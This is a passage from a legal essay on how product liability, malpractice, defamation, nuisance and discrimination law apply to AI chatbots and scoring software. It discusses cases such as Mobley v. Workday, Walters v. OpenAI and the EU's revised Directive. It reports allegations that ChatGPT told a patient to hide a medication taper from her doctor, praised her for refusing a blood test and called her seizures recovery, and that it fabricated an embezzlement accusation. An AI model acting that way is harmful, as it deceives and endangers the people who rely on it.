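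A third suit, *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI*, concerns Sam Nelson, a student who died of an overdose after ChatGPT gave him information about doses and drug interactions. His case is the closest to the hypothetical one of the man with two medicines. His family alleges defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. All three suits are in California state courts, and their allegations are still unproven.

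The judges in *Winter v. Putnam*, the mushroom guide case, would have asked whether ChatGPT's answers were more like an aeronautical chart or a book. Wan's schedule looks like a chart, because it gave one person doses to follow step by step. But the chart cases involved errors that anyone could measure, and any error in Wan's schedule is harder to establish. The official American label for lamotrigine recommends reducing the dose in stages over at least two weeks, and her schedule was 25 days long.

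Her family's more damaging allegations are that ChatGPT later sped up the reductions and described her seizures and other symptoms as part of recovery (WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026)). It allegedly advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan and praised her for declining a blood test that would have revealed it. Her logs contain at least 158 questions about tapering, and ChatGPT only occasionally told her to talk to her doctors. A lawyer can present all this as a missing safeguard, without arguing that any single sentence was a defective product.

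Winters's lawyers take that approach. Most of the defects they list also appear in the earlier ChatGPT suits, but they add that ChatGPT had no way to end a conversation during a medical emergency. They argue that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT refuse here, since it already refuses requests for copyrighted song lyrics. The comparison is weak, because software can recognise a request for lyrics much more easily than it can tell a harmless twinge from a blood clot, and cutting off a frightened patient could be dangerous.

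The lawyers' better point is that ChatGPT's reminders to see a doctor became rarer as the conversations grew longer. An expert could test this by running many long medical conversations and counting the reminders, and restoring them would cost OpenAI very little. Other parts of the complaint need work. In the passage on consumer expectations, the lawyers write that a chatbot should not encourage "delusional and conspiratorial convictions", an allegation from other ChatGPT suits that has little to do with a blood clot.

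A court will probably be more willing to allow claims about reminders and escalation than a claim that the wrong answer was itself the defect. The European Union's revised Directive makes a similar distinction by excluding information as such from its definition of a product.

Research on medical chatbots helps both claimants and developers. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* (2026) describes a randomised study by the Oxford Internet Institute with more than 1,200 participants. People who used chatbots chose the right course of action less than half the time, no more often than people who used an ordinary search engine. The chatbots identified the condition in 94 per cent of cases when researchers gave them the full details, but users had left out symptoms and the chatbots had not asked about them. OpenAI can blame the users for this, while claimants can answer that a system people consult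 about their health should ask follow-up questions.

Another study tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, on 60 cases written by clinicians. In 51.6 per cent of the true emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough. This is poor evidence about Winters's conversations, which took place months earlier on GPT-4o.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced a newer model that, by its own count, had 71 per cent fewer factual problems on health. Strict liability gives California claimants a practical advantage in using such improvements as evidence. Courts normally exclude evidence of later improvements offered to prove negligence, since companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the Supreme Court of California held that the state's version of this rule does not apply to strict liability. Winters could therefore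 show a jury the improved model, though OpenAI would reply that nobody knew how to build it in 2025.

Causation is easier to prove than in the cases about depression or delusion, because the injuries have known physical mechanisms. Long immobility can cause blood clots. After Wan's death, her blood contained 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre, against a laboratory range of 3 to 14. But this kind of sudden death also happens to people who take their medicine as prescribed, so her parents will need an expert to explain how much the low level of the drug raised the risk. Winters will have to explain why he stayed at home when his family urged him to get medical help.

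### Whether the law of malpractice fits better

The lawyers in these suits also argue that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence. In a press release from Tech Justice Law, Matthew Bergman, one of Winters's lawyers, said that a physician who gave such advice "would be guilty of medical malpractice".

In some ways malpractice law suits bad advice better than product liability does. Careful doctors are sometimes wrong, so a doctor is liable only if the advice fell below what a reasonably competent doctor would have given. A jury could apply that standard to Wan's case without understanding how a language model works, because no competent doctor would help a patient hide a change of medicine from her own physician.

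But malpractice law assumes a professional who has accepted a patient. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals (CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026)).

Winters's lawyers try to get round this with negligence per se, a rule under which breaking a safety statute creates a presumption of carelessness. They rely on two California statutes. One forbids practising medicine without a certificate. The other, section 4999.9 of the Business and Professions Code, forbids AI systems to use terms implying that a licensed human is providing the care. Section 4999.9 took effect on 1 January 2026, almost six months after Winters's embolism, so it is hard to see how OpenAI could have broken it in his case. It was in force when Wan began her taper, but a confident tone is weak evidence that ChatGPT implied a licensed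 person was answering.

The older statute has a different weakness, because advice can be sound even if the person giving it has no licence. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient became paralysed after an unlicensed chiropractor treated her. New York's highest court held that the missing licence did not prove negligence and that she had to show he had treated her without proper skill. New York's legislature later changed the rule, but a judge elsewhere who followed *Brown* would require Winters to call doctors to testify about what a competent practitioner would have told him.

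The man with the two medicines has a simpler option. Under section 311 of the second Restatement, someone who carelessly gives false information is liable for physical harm to a person who reasonably relied on it. He would not have to show that the chatbot was a product or that its answers were medical practice. He would have to prove carelessness, and OpenAI would argue that relying on ChatGPT was unreasonable because the app told users to check important information. According to Winters's lawyers, OpenAI has also had a policy since October 2025 that prohibits using ChatGPT for personal medical advice without a licensed professional. OpenAI will find it harder to argue that reliance was unreasonable against a user of ChatGPT Health, which it launched less than three months after changing the policy.

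### Advice that only costs money

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a shopkeeper that she can deduct a large expense, and the tax authority fines her $9,000. Under the economic loss rule, she cannot recover the fine through product liability, even if she can prove that the chatbot was defective, because she was not injured and none of her property was damaged.

The rule comes from *Seely v. White Motor Co.* (1965), in which the buyer of a heavy truck found that it bounced violently and the dealer could not repair it. One day the brakes failed and the truck overturned, but the buyer was unhurt. He sued for his payments and lost profits. Traynor, who had written *Greenman* two years earlier, let him recover both, but only because the manufacturer had promised in writing that the truck was free from defects. Strict liability would not have helped him. In Traynor's view, a manufacturer should answer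 for the physical injuries its products cause, but a buyer can fairly bear the risk that a product will disappoint him financially unless the manufacturer has promised otherwise.

The US Supreme Court adopted much the same rule for maritime cases in *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986). Turbines on four oil tankers had failed, damaging only themselves, and the companies chartering the ships sued for repair costs and lost income. A unanimous court held that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no duty in tort to keep a product from damaging itself. Businesses can bargain over that risk in their contracts, and the court feared that contract law would otherwise "drown in a sea of tort".

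That reasoning doesn't fully fit the shopkeeper's case, because she never had a chance to bargain over her chatbot's terms. The other reason for the rule, fear of open-ended liability, fits better. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to make careless accountants liable to everyone who had relied on a company's balance sheet. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A recurring error in a popular chatbot could affect millions of taxpayers, far more than the few hundred lenders and investors a careless accountant might mislead.

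She can still try other kinds of claim, each of which has a catch:

- A contract claim depends on what the company promised. OpenAI's terms have promised no accuracy, and have capped its liability at $100 or the user's payments over the previous year, whichever is greater.
- Negligent misrepresentation covers financial loss. Under section 552 of the second Restatement, a business that carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their transactions is liable to the limited group it meant to guide. A chatbot company would argue that it never meant to guide this transaction.
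- Consumer protection law may not require proof of carelessness, but the remedy can be small. A private claimant under California's Unfair Competition Law, which Winters also invokes, can recover the money she paid the company, such as her subscription, and obtain a court order. She can't recover the fine.

A misrepresentation claim works much better against a business whose chatbot gives wrong information about what the business sells. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt needed to travel after his grandmother's death, and the airline's website chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Air Canada refused him the discount because its actual policy did not allow applications after travel. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small disputes, found negligent misrepresentation and awarded him about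 C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page of its site, but the tribunal saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of a company's website against another. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is sound. An airline knows its own fares, and it profits when customers trust its answers. The company behind a general chatbot has made no comparable commitment about tax law.

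People or companies that never used a chatbot may still lose money because of it. The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI after Graciela Dela Torre, its opponent in a lawsuit, used ChatGPT to prepare 21 motions, a subpoena, and eight notices and statements, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. When she lost a motion, she used ChatGPT to bring another suit. Nippon says OpenAI practised law without a licence and harmed Nippon's finances and reputation. OpenAI says the complaint has no merit.

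Nippon's claim is weak under injury law. It did not rely on anything ChatGPT wrote, so misrepresentation law gives it little help, and courts are especially reluctant to compensate third parties for purely financial losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the Supreme Court of California denied recovery to businesses that lost customers when a huge gas leak drove thousands of residents from their homes. Those businesses were much closer to the wrong than Nippon was. Courts can also penalize people who file abusive motions.

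### Damage to reputation

Defamation is a false statement of fact, communicated to someone else, that damages a person's reputation. At common law, liability was strict, so a newspaper that confused two men with the same name was liable to the innocent one no matter how carefully it had checked.

In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court required public officials suing for defamation to prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. It soon extended this requirement to public figures. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), it allowed private people to recover damages by proving less than actual malice, but forbade states to impose liability without fault. A later decision loosened some limits on damages for statements on purely private matters, and lawyers still dispute whether it also loosened the fault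 requirement.

If a claimant could treat a false sentence as a product defect, she would not have to prove fault, and this would restore the strict liability for defamation that *Gertz* abolished. Courts are unlikely to allow this. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), a famous preacher sued a magazine for emotional distress over a crude parody, and the Supreme Court required him to prove actual malice, as he would have had to for libel. Product liability also fits the loss poorly, because harm to reputation is neither bodily injury nor property damage.

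*Walters v. OpenAI* was the first American suit to test whether a chatbot's developer is liable for defamation. In May 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, and asked for a summary. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money while serving as its treasurer. Walters had never been its treasurer and had nothing to do with the lawsuit. When Riehl asked for the relevant passage, ChatGPT invented one and then an entire complaint with a wrong case number, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*.

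Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia state court let the case proceed at first, but granted OpenAI summary judgment on 19 May 2025. Gibson Dunn (2025), one of the law firms that represented OpenAI, gives three grounds for the decision:

1. The output had no defamatory meaning. OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can invent things, and this conversation contained many signs that a reasonable reader should not take the answer as fact.
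2. Walters could not prove fault. He had no evidence that OpenAI knew of the falsehood or recklessly disregarded it. He could not show negligence either, because OpenAI had worked hard to reduce such errors and to warn people about them.
3. He could not recover damages. Riehl had checked the story with the foundation's founder, who told him it was false, and he never published it.

The ground on damages is the most convincing, because the only person who read the false statement soon learned the truth. The ground on meaning is sound on these facts but would be troubling as a general rule. Walters's lawyers compared OpenAI to a gossip who begins every accusation with "Now this may not be true, but…". If a standing disclaimer were enough, a chatbot that carried one could never defame anyone, even when its readers believed what it said.

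The finding on negligence is also open to question. OpenAI's lawyers stressed that the company led the industry in reducing errors, but a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios, though few tug companies supplied them. A claimant could similarly propose a check that compares an answer's quotations with the source before the user sees them. The law professor Eugene Volokh has suggested that courts could treat the lack of such a check as negligent design. This would bring the idea of a safer alternative into libel law while keeping the requirement of fault.

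Later claimants have brought stronger facts, and some have sued larger companies.

| Suit | Alleged false statement | Outcome or status |
|---|---|---|
| *Battle v. Microsoft* | Bing merged a businessman with a convicted terrorist who had a similar name | Sent to private arbitration in 2024 |
| *Starbuck v. Meta* | Meta's chatbot said a conservative activist took part in the Capitol riot of January 2021 | Settled in August 2025 |
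| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* | An AI summary above the search results said Minnesota's attorney general was suing a solar company | No ruling on the merits by the end of 2025 |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | Google's models accused the same activist of sexual assault and other crimes | Filed in October 2025, with no ruling on the merits that year |

Wolf River Electric's case avoids most of the problems that defeated Walters. The company says that customers cancelled contracts after seeing the summary, so it can point to readers who believed the statement and to money it lost as a result. If the court treats it as a private figure, it will have to prove only negligence. Robby Starbuck is probably a public figure and would have to prove actual malice, but he says that he told Meta about the falsehoods and that they continued for months. If so, Meta cannot say it did not know about them during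 that time.

That suggests a workable rule that would require a company to act once someone reports that its chatbot has made a specific false claim about them. Complying would cost far less than preventing every error in advance. But it would be harder for a chatbot company than for a newspaper, because the company has no single article to withdraw and has to stop the model from producing the same accusation in different words.

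### Falsehoods that harm the public

Suppose a chatbot gives thousands of people in one county the wrong deadline for registering to vote. Some of them lose their vote, which may change the result of a close election. Product liability doesn't compensate them, since a lost vote is neither a bodily injury nor damage to property. The losing candidate has suffered a serious loss, but would have to prove how many people saw the answer, believed it, missed the deadline because of it and would have voted for her.

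A public body could try suing for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares. The usual examples are a blocked road and a polluted river. It does not have to identify any injured person, and it can ask for abatement, an order to remove the nuisance or pay for its removal. A private person can sue only if her harm differs in kind from everyone else's.

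States and cities have sued the makers of lead paint and opioids for public nuisance, with mixed results. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a ruling that made three paint companies pay to remove lead from older homes. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson. It held that nuisance law does not cover making, marketing and selling lawful products, partly because a manufacturer cannot control a product after selling it. This last reason is much less persuasive for a chatbot, because the company runs it on its own computers and can correct it in a day.

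Calling a chatbot a product may defeat a public nuisance claim. In December 2024, the Ohio Supreme Court held that the state's product liability statute had abolished public nuisance claims based on the sale of a product. Other states may follow, and then a ruling that a chatbot is a product would help injured users but hurt states trying to protect the public. Ohio might be an exception, because its statute defines a product as a tangible thing. If a court there held that software is not a product, it would have less reason to bar the nuisance claim.

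Free speech is a larger obstacle. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and a majority of the justices rejected the view that falsehood alone removes constitutional protection. Federal appeals courts later struck down Minnesota and Ohio laws against false statements in political campaigns, largely because officials or rivals could use them to punish opponents during an election. A nuisance suit over a chatbot's account of a candidate's record would carry the same danger, because a state attorney general would decide which falsehoods to pursue.

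A wrong registration deadline differs from a political claim because anyone can check it against the election office's website. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court remarked that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Chatbot errors are rarely intentional, so the remark does not settle the matter, but it suggests that judges would be more tolerant of rules about dates and places than of rules about political claims. A court could order a company to have its chatbot refer questions about voting procedure to the official website. The chatbot could still discuss candidates, and the court would not have to estimate how many votes were lost because of the error.

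## Discriminatory decisions

The 58-year-old nurse whose job application a hospital's software marked down has a weaker product liability claim than almost anyone harmed by a chatbot. She has lost a chance of a job, and perhaps some dignity. The economic loss rule that prevents the shopkeeper from recovering her tax fine also prevents the nurse from recovering, and it would do the same to a family who lost a mortgage or flat because of a biased score. The European Union's revised Directive also does not cover discrimination by itself.

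The nurse did not buy or use the software either. That alone would not defeat her claim, since courts let bystanders sue over defective machines, but it makes the usual tests awkward to apply. The hospital is the customer, and it may be satisfied with software that rejects good older nurses as long as enough good younger ones get through. A warning about the bias would go to the hospital, which might not act on it.

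She may also never learn that anything went wrong. Gladys Escola knew that a bottle had exploded in her hand, but the nurse has a rejection email that would look the same if the software were fair. In an earlier suit against Uber, a federal judge refused to infer a disparity from one man's dismissal because it was "a single data point". People refused a loan are slightly better off because federal law makes lenders give reasons, but they can't tell from those reasons how the lender treated other applicants.

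### How discrimination law finds the pattern

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. The requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company could not show that they predicted job performance. The court held them unlawful even without proof that the company meant to discriminate. Lawyers call this theory disparate impact, and Congress wrote it into Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, in 1991.

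A disparate impact claim proceeds much like a design defect claim:

| Step | Design defect | Disparate impact under Title VII |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The design caused the claimant's injury | A specific practice caused a significant disparity between groups |
| Justification | In California, the company must show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks | The employer must show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business |
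| Alternative | In many states, the claimant must prove a reasonable alternative design | The claimant can still win by showing a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt |

Suppose a hospital's software screens 1,000 white and 500 Black applicants for technician jobs and gives extra points to people who live nearby. It passes 300 of the white applicants (30 per cent) and 100 of the Black applicants (20 per cent), so the ratio of the Black pass rate to the white pass rate is 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule in federal guidelines from 1978, enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

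The rule is only a rough guide because it ignores the number of applicants. Courts therefore also ask how likely it is that the gap arose by chance, and they usually become suspicious when it exceeds two or three standard deviations.

| White and Black applicants | Share who pass | Ratio | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 500 | 30 and 20 per cent | 0.67 | 4.1 |
| 20 and 10 | 30 and 20 per cent | 0.67 | 0.6 |
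| 50,000 and 50,000 | 30 and 27 per cent | 0.90 | 10.5 |

The small employer in the second row fails the four-fifths rule with a result that could easily be due to chance, while the large employer in the third row passes with a result that almost certainly isn't. A vendor whose software screens millions of people will often be in the large employer's position.

The hospital might defend its software by showing that people who live nearby stay in the job longer. The applicants could then propose a version that ignores distance. Suppose this version passes 270 white and 130 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.96 between the two groups' pass rates, and 10.5 per cent of the people it selects leave within a year, compared with 10 per cent under the original. Deciding whether it serves the hospital well enough involves the same kind of judgement as deciding whether a safer machine costs too much.

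The resemblance does not extend to proving who lost what. If Black applicants had passed at the white rate, 150 would have got through instead of 100, so 50 of the 400 rejected Black applicants lost their place because of the disparity. The chance that any one rejected applicant was among the 50 is 12.5 per cent, far below what an injury claim requires. In a discrimination case, a judge can order the hospital to stop using the software, divide lost pay among the group, or require the hospital to show that a particular person would have failed anyway. But Title VII allows no damages for distress in a disparate impact case, so the affront itself goes uncompensated.

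The nurse has a harder case than these applicants because her claim is about age discrimination, which the 1978 guidelines do not cover. Under the federal age discrimination law, an employer can defend a practice by showing that it was based on a reasonable factor other than age, even if a less discriminatory alternative was available.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 through Workday, whose software many employers use to collect and screen applications, and got none of them. One employer turned him down for a role that he says matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. Another rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023, he sued Workday rather than the employers.

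*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, rejected at the pleading stage Workday's argument that it was only a software vendor. Federal discrimination laws cover "any agent" of an employer, and the plaintiff, Mobley, had plausibly alleged that employers had given Workday the job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. A company that sells spreadsheets would not be an agent just because an employer used one to filter out everyone over 40, since the employer alone would be making the choice.

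Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly built a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer conceded that an employer who did not know about this would not be liable for intentional discrimination. It seemed nobody would be liable for it unless the vendor could be liable as an agent.

Mobley could not show what happened to other applicants, so Lin relied on Mobley's own record. She compared his rejections to those of more than a hundred similar people, all turned down by one employer. That was enough to let him proceed, but the comparison was generous to him. Unlike those people, who each had their own CV, he presumably sent out much the same one each time, and a weakness in it could explain many of his rejections. Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending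 them.

In May 2025 Lin allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a collective action, in which each person must opt in. She reasoned that the question of whether Workday's system disadvantages older people has the same answer for all of them (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). Workday suggested that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, but Lin replied that widespread discrimination, if it occurred, was no reason to leave its victims uninformed. Later that year she included two more features, Spotlight and Fetch, from a product called HiredScore (HR Dive).

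Two rulings in 2026 widened the case:

- In March, Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law (HR Dive (2026)). Federal appeals courts covering Illinois and Florida, among other states, have held the opposite, so the nurse's claim could depend on where she lives.
- In June, she let claims under California's discrimination law proceed, although some of the applicants live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report that she also held Workday directly liable under that law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable, if the allegations are true.

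The June ruling puts Workday in a position close to a manufacturer's. The vendor is responsible for harm from a tool it designed, wherever that harm occurs, and the claimant does not need to prove a physical injury.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. According to BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), they cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of those people. It also says the plaintiffs'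 expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

Those arguments are serious. Mobley's own rejections were enough to start the case, but he now needs selection rates like those in the hospital example. The missing ages may not defeat his claim, since an expert could estimate many of them from graduation years.

Workday also points out that applicants describe the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Comparing the two groups is the right way to separate the software's effect from the job market's, but rejected applicants' recollections cannot show whether older people did relatively worse where the feature was on. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

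### The SafeRent settlement

SafeRent Solutions scores prospective tenants for landlords. In 2022 two Black women in Massachusetts, Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, sued the company with a community organisation, alleging that its scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants who paid with housing vouchers. Vouchers cover more than 73 per cent of the rent on average, but SafeRent's formula ignored them while counting debts unrelated to renting (Cohen Milstein's *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*). The proposed improvement was to include vouchers in the score, which was obvious because the score is meant to predict whether the landlord will get the rent.

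SafeRent's defence was much like Workday's. The company said that landlords made the final decision, as Fortune (2024) reports. In July 2023 Judge Angel Kelley let the federal housing claims proceed because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that landlords relied solely on the score.

The case settled for $2.275 million, and Kelley gave final approval in November 2024. SafeRent admitted no liability, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) bars anyone from using the settlement as evidence of wrongdoing. For five years, SafeRent must require landlords who want a score to certify that the applicant has no voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). The settlement protects voucher holders from the old formula but leaves open whether a court would have found the formula unlawful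 or a better one feasible.

### Federal policy since April 2025

The federal government had supported both sets of claimants. The Justice Department filed a statement in the SafeRent case in January 2023, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, argued in 2024 that Workday could be liable, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

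On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement (Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*). The EEOC then told staff to close pending complaints that relied on the theory by the end of September. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to abandon the theory in lending, and in December the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

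An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so private claimants can still sue, and Lin let the age claims proceed as a collective action three weeks after Trump signed the order. But the change hurts people in the nurse's position most. An agency can demand an employer's hiring data before anyone files a lawsuit, while she would have to find a lawyer willing to sue with only a rejection email as evidence. Housing claims may be less secure than job claims, because they depend on a 5–4 Supreme Court decision from 2015.

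### When bias injures the body

Product liability fits much better when a device works worse for one group and people in that group get hurt. The clearest example is the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger.

A 2020 study examined hospital patients whose oximeters showed a fairly safe oxygen level of 92 to 96 per cent. According to Roots Community Health Center's *First Amended Complaint* (2024), the true level was below 88 per cent in about 11.5 per cent of cases for Black patients and 3.6 per cent for white patients. The error is dangerous because it makes a sick person look well, so doctors may delay or withhold treatment, as Oza (2024) explains in *Fingertip oxygen sensors can fail on dark skin*.

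A patient harmed in this way would avoid most of the nurse's problems. An oximeter is a tangible product, and organ damage from lack of oxygen is a bodily injury. The group figures also help with causation. If the device had worked as well for Black patients as for white ones, about 69 per cent of their dangerous misreadings would not have occurred, which is above the 50 per cent a claimant needs to prove causation. The patient would still have to show that the false reading delayed treatment and that the delay caused the damage, but a laboratory blood test in the hospital record might show the patient's true oxygen level at the time.

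There is also evidence of a safer alternative. In a laboratory study of people with dark skin and weak blood flow, a Masimo device missed dangerously low oxygen in about 30 per cent of readings, while a competing Nellcor device did so in about 8 per cent. Pennic (2026) reports in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* that in July 2026 US regulators cleared a Philips sensor with an average error of 1.6 per cent across skin tones. California claimants could use later improvements such as this as evidence under strict liability.

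The warnings were also weak. Some manuals mentioned that dark skin could make readings inaccurate, but not that the readings tended to be too high. A nurse who knows only that a reading may be wrong cannot tell whether to worry about a patient who seems fine.

The main lawsuit over oximeters that fail on dark skin is not a product liability claim. Roots, a clinic in Oakland, California, sued pharmacies and manufacturers in November 2023 under the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws. It asked for an order to stop sales or require warnings, not damages for injured patients, so no court has had to decide in that case whether such an oximeter is defective. Medtronic, which makes the Nellcor oximeter, settled in 2024 and agreed to give California hospitals labels and brochures about the problem, while the suit continued against other companies (MedTech Dive).

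AI can cause similar injuries. A skin cancer detector trained mostly on pale skin might miss melanomas on dark skin, and a patient whose cancer spread as a result would have much the same claim as the oximeter patient.

Software that allocates care is a harder case. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that a widely used program for offering extra help to very sick patients predicted their medical costs rather than how sick they were. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated how sick Black patients were. The researchers estimated that correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A patient who was denied the extra help and fell seriously ill would have a bodily injury. But the vendor could cite *Rodgers v. Christie*, the case over the bail score, and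 argue that a ranking is a recommendation and not a product.

### Treating bias as a defect

Some legal scholars want discrimination law to borrow more from the law of accidents. David Oppenheimer proposed in 1993 that employers be liable for negligent discrimination when they fail to prevent bias they should have expected. Ifeoma Ajunwa suggested in 2020 that some automated hiring practices are so suspect that the employer should have to prove them fair. She calls this "discrimination per se", after negligence per se.

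*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), by Emily Black and colleagues, comes closest to a design defect rule. It argues that developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate but treat groups differently, so companies should have a legal duty to make a reasonable search for a less discriminatory one before they use a model on people. This duty would help the nurse considerably, because she can't run that search herself.

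Treating bias as a product defect does not make a lost job the kind of injury that product liability covers. Courts would have to make an exception to the economic loss rule, and it is hard to see why a rejected job applicant should qualify when a shopkeeper who loses money because of an AI's wrong tax answer does not. The best argument for an exception is that legislatures have already singled out discrimination as a wrong that deserves compensation. But that is a reason to strengthen discrimination statutes, which can cover lost jobs without an exception to the rule.

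People also find it harder to agree on a fair design than on a safe one. Suppose one group of borrowers defaults more often than another. A credit score that means the same thing for both groups will usually reject more of the reliable borrowers in the first group. A lender can correct that only by letting the same score mean different things for each group. Someone can argue that either version is the better design. Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas concluded in a 2024 paper that no purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory algorithm will work, and that courts will need a standard of reasonableness.

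Employers also fear that correcting a disparity will expose them to a lawsuit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New Haven had discriminated against white and Hispanic firefighters by discarding a promotion test after no Black candidate scored high enough for immediate promotion. A vendor that compares several models before anyone applies faces less legal risk than New Haven did, because it takes nothing away from people who have already passed.

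Charles Sullivan and Sandra Sperino, who study employment law, have criticised courts for applying accident law to discrimination cases, partly because this can narrow workers' protection. In Workday's case, for example, the company already argues that recruiters, not its software, decide whom to reject, and accident law might treat their decisions as a superseding cause.

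## The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive

American judges are deciding case by case whether software is a product and which mental injuries count. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) largely answers both questions in advance for the European Union. It replaces a 1985 directive and keeps that law's main rule, strict liability for defective products. Only individuals, not companies, can claim under it.

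A directive requires member states to change their own laws, so a claimant in Munich will sue under the German statute that implements this one. The states may not make their rules stricter or more lenient unless the directive allows it. The binding rules are in the articles. The recitals before them explain what the legislators meant, and courts use them to interpret the articles but do not treat them as binding. Some of the most important sentences about AI are in the recitals.

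### Software and services

Article 4 defines a product as any movable thing, including electricity, raw materials and software. Under recital 13, software includes AI systems, whether people install them or use them over the internet. A European court therefore cannot reject a claim on the ground that an app is intangible, which was one of Judge Kuhl's reasons in Los Angeles. A free chatbot is also covered if a company supplies it in the course of business.

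Services as such remain outside the Directive, so courts will have to distinguish software that people use online from services that companies perform with software. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) proposes a test based on who chose the program, who decides when to run it, who types in the input and who checks the result. It compares the distinction to that between a woman driving her own car and taking a taxi, where the company uses the car on her behalf. The institute is a private body of lawyers whose earlier drafts influenced the Directive, but its views do not bind courts.

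The user of a companion chatbot does all four, and the European Law Institute regards such a chatbot as clearly a product. The last point fits least well, because someone who asks about medicines often can't check the answer, though nobody at the company checks it either.

Social media is harder to classify as a product, because the company runs the feed and picks what each person sees. The institute suggests relying on *Veedfald* (2001), a case about a defective fluid that damaged a kidney before a transplant. The hospital's operator had made the fluid for its own use, and the EU's Court of Justice held that this did not exempt it from the 1985 law. A platform might similarly be the manufacturer of its own recommendation software. The institute concedes that the Court may refuse to separate a feed's algorithm from the service around it. European claimants may therefore find it easier to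 start a case over a chatbot than over Instagram, whereas in America the social media cases have gone furthest.

Whether a chatbot is a service doesn't matter when it is part of another product. Under recital 17, a digital service counts as a component if a product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer controls it. The recital's examples include a voice assistant and the live traffic data in a navigation system. The maker of a talking toy would therefore be responsible for what its online chatbot does to a child.

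### Krone and the horseradish poultice

Recital 13 also contains the sentence that AI companies are most likely to rely on: "Information is not, however, to be considered a product". The recital gives e-books, media files and source code as examples.

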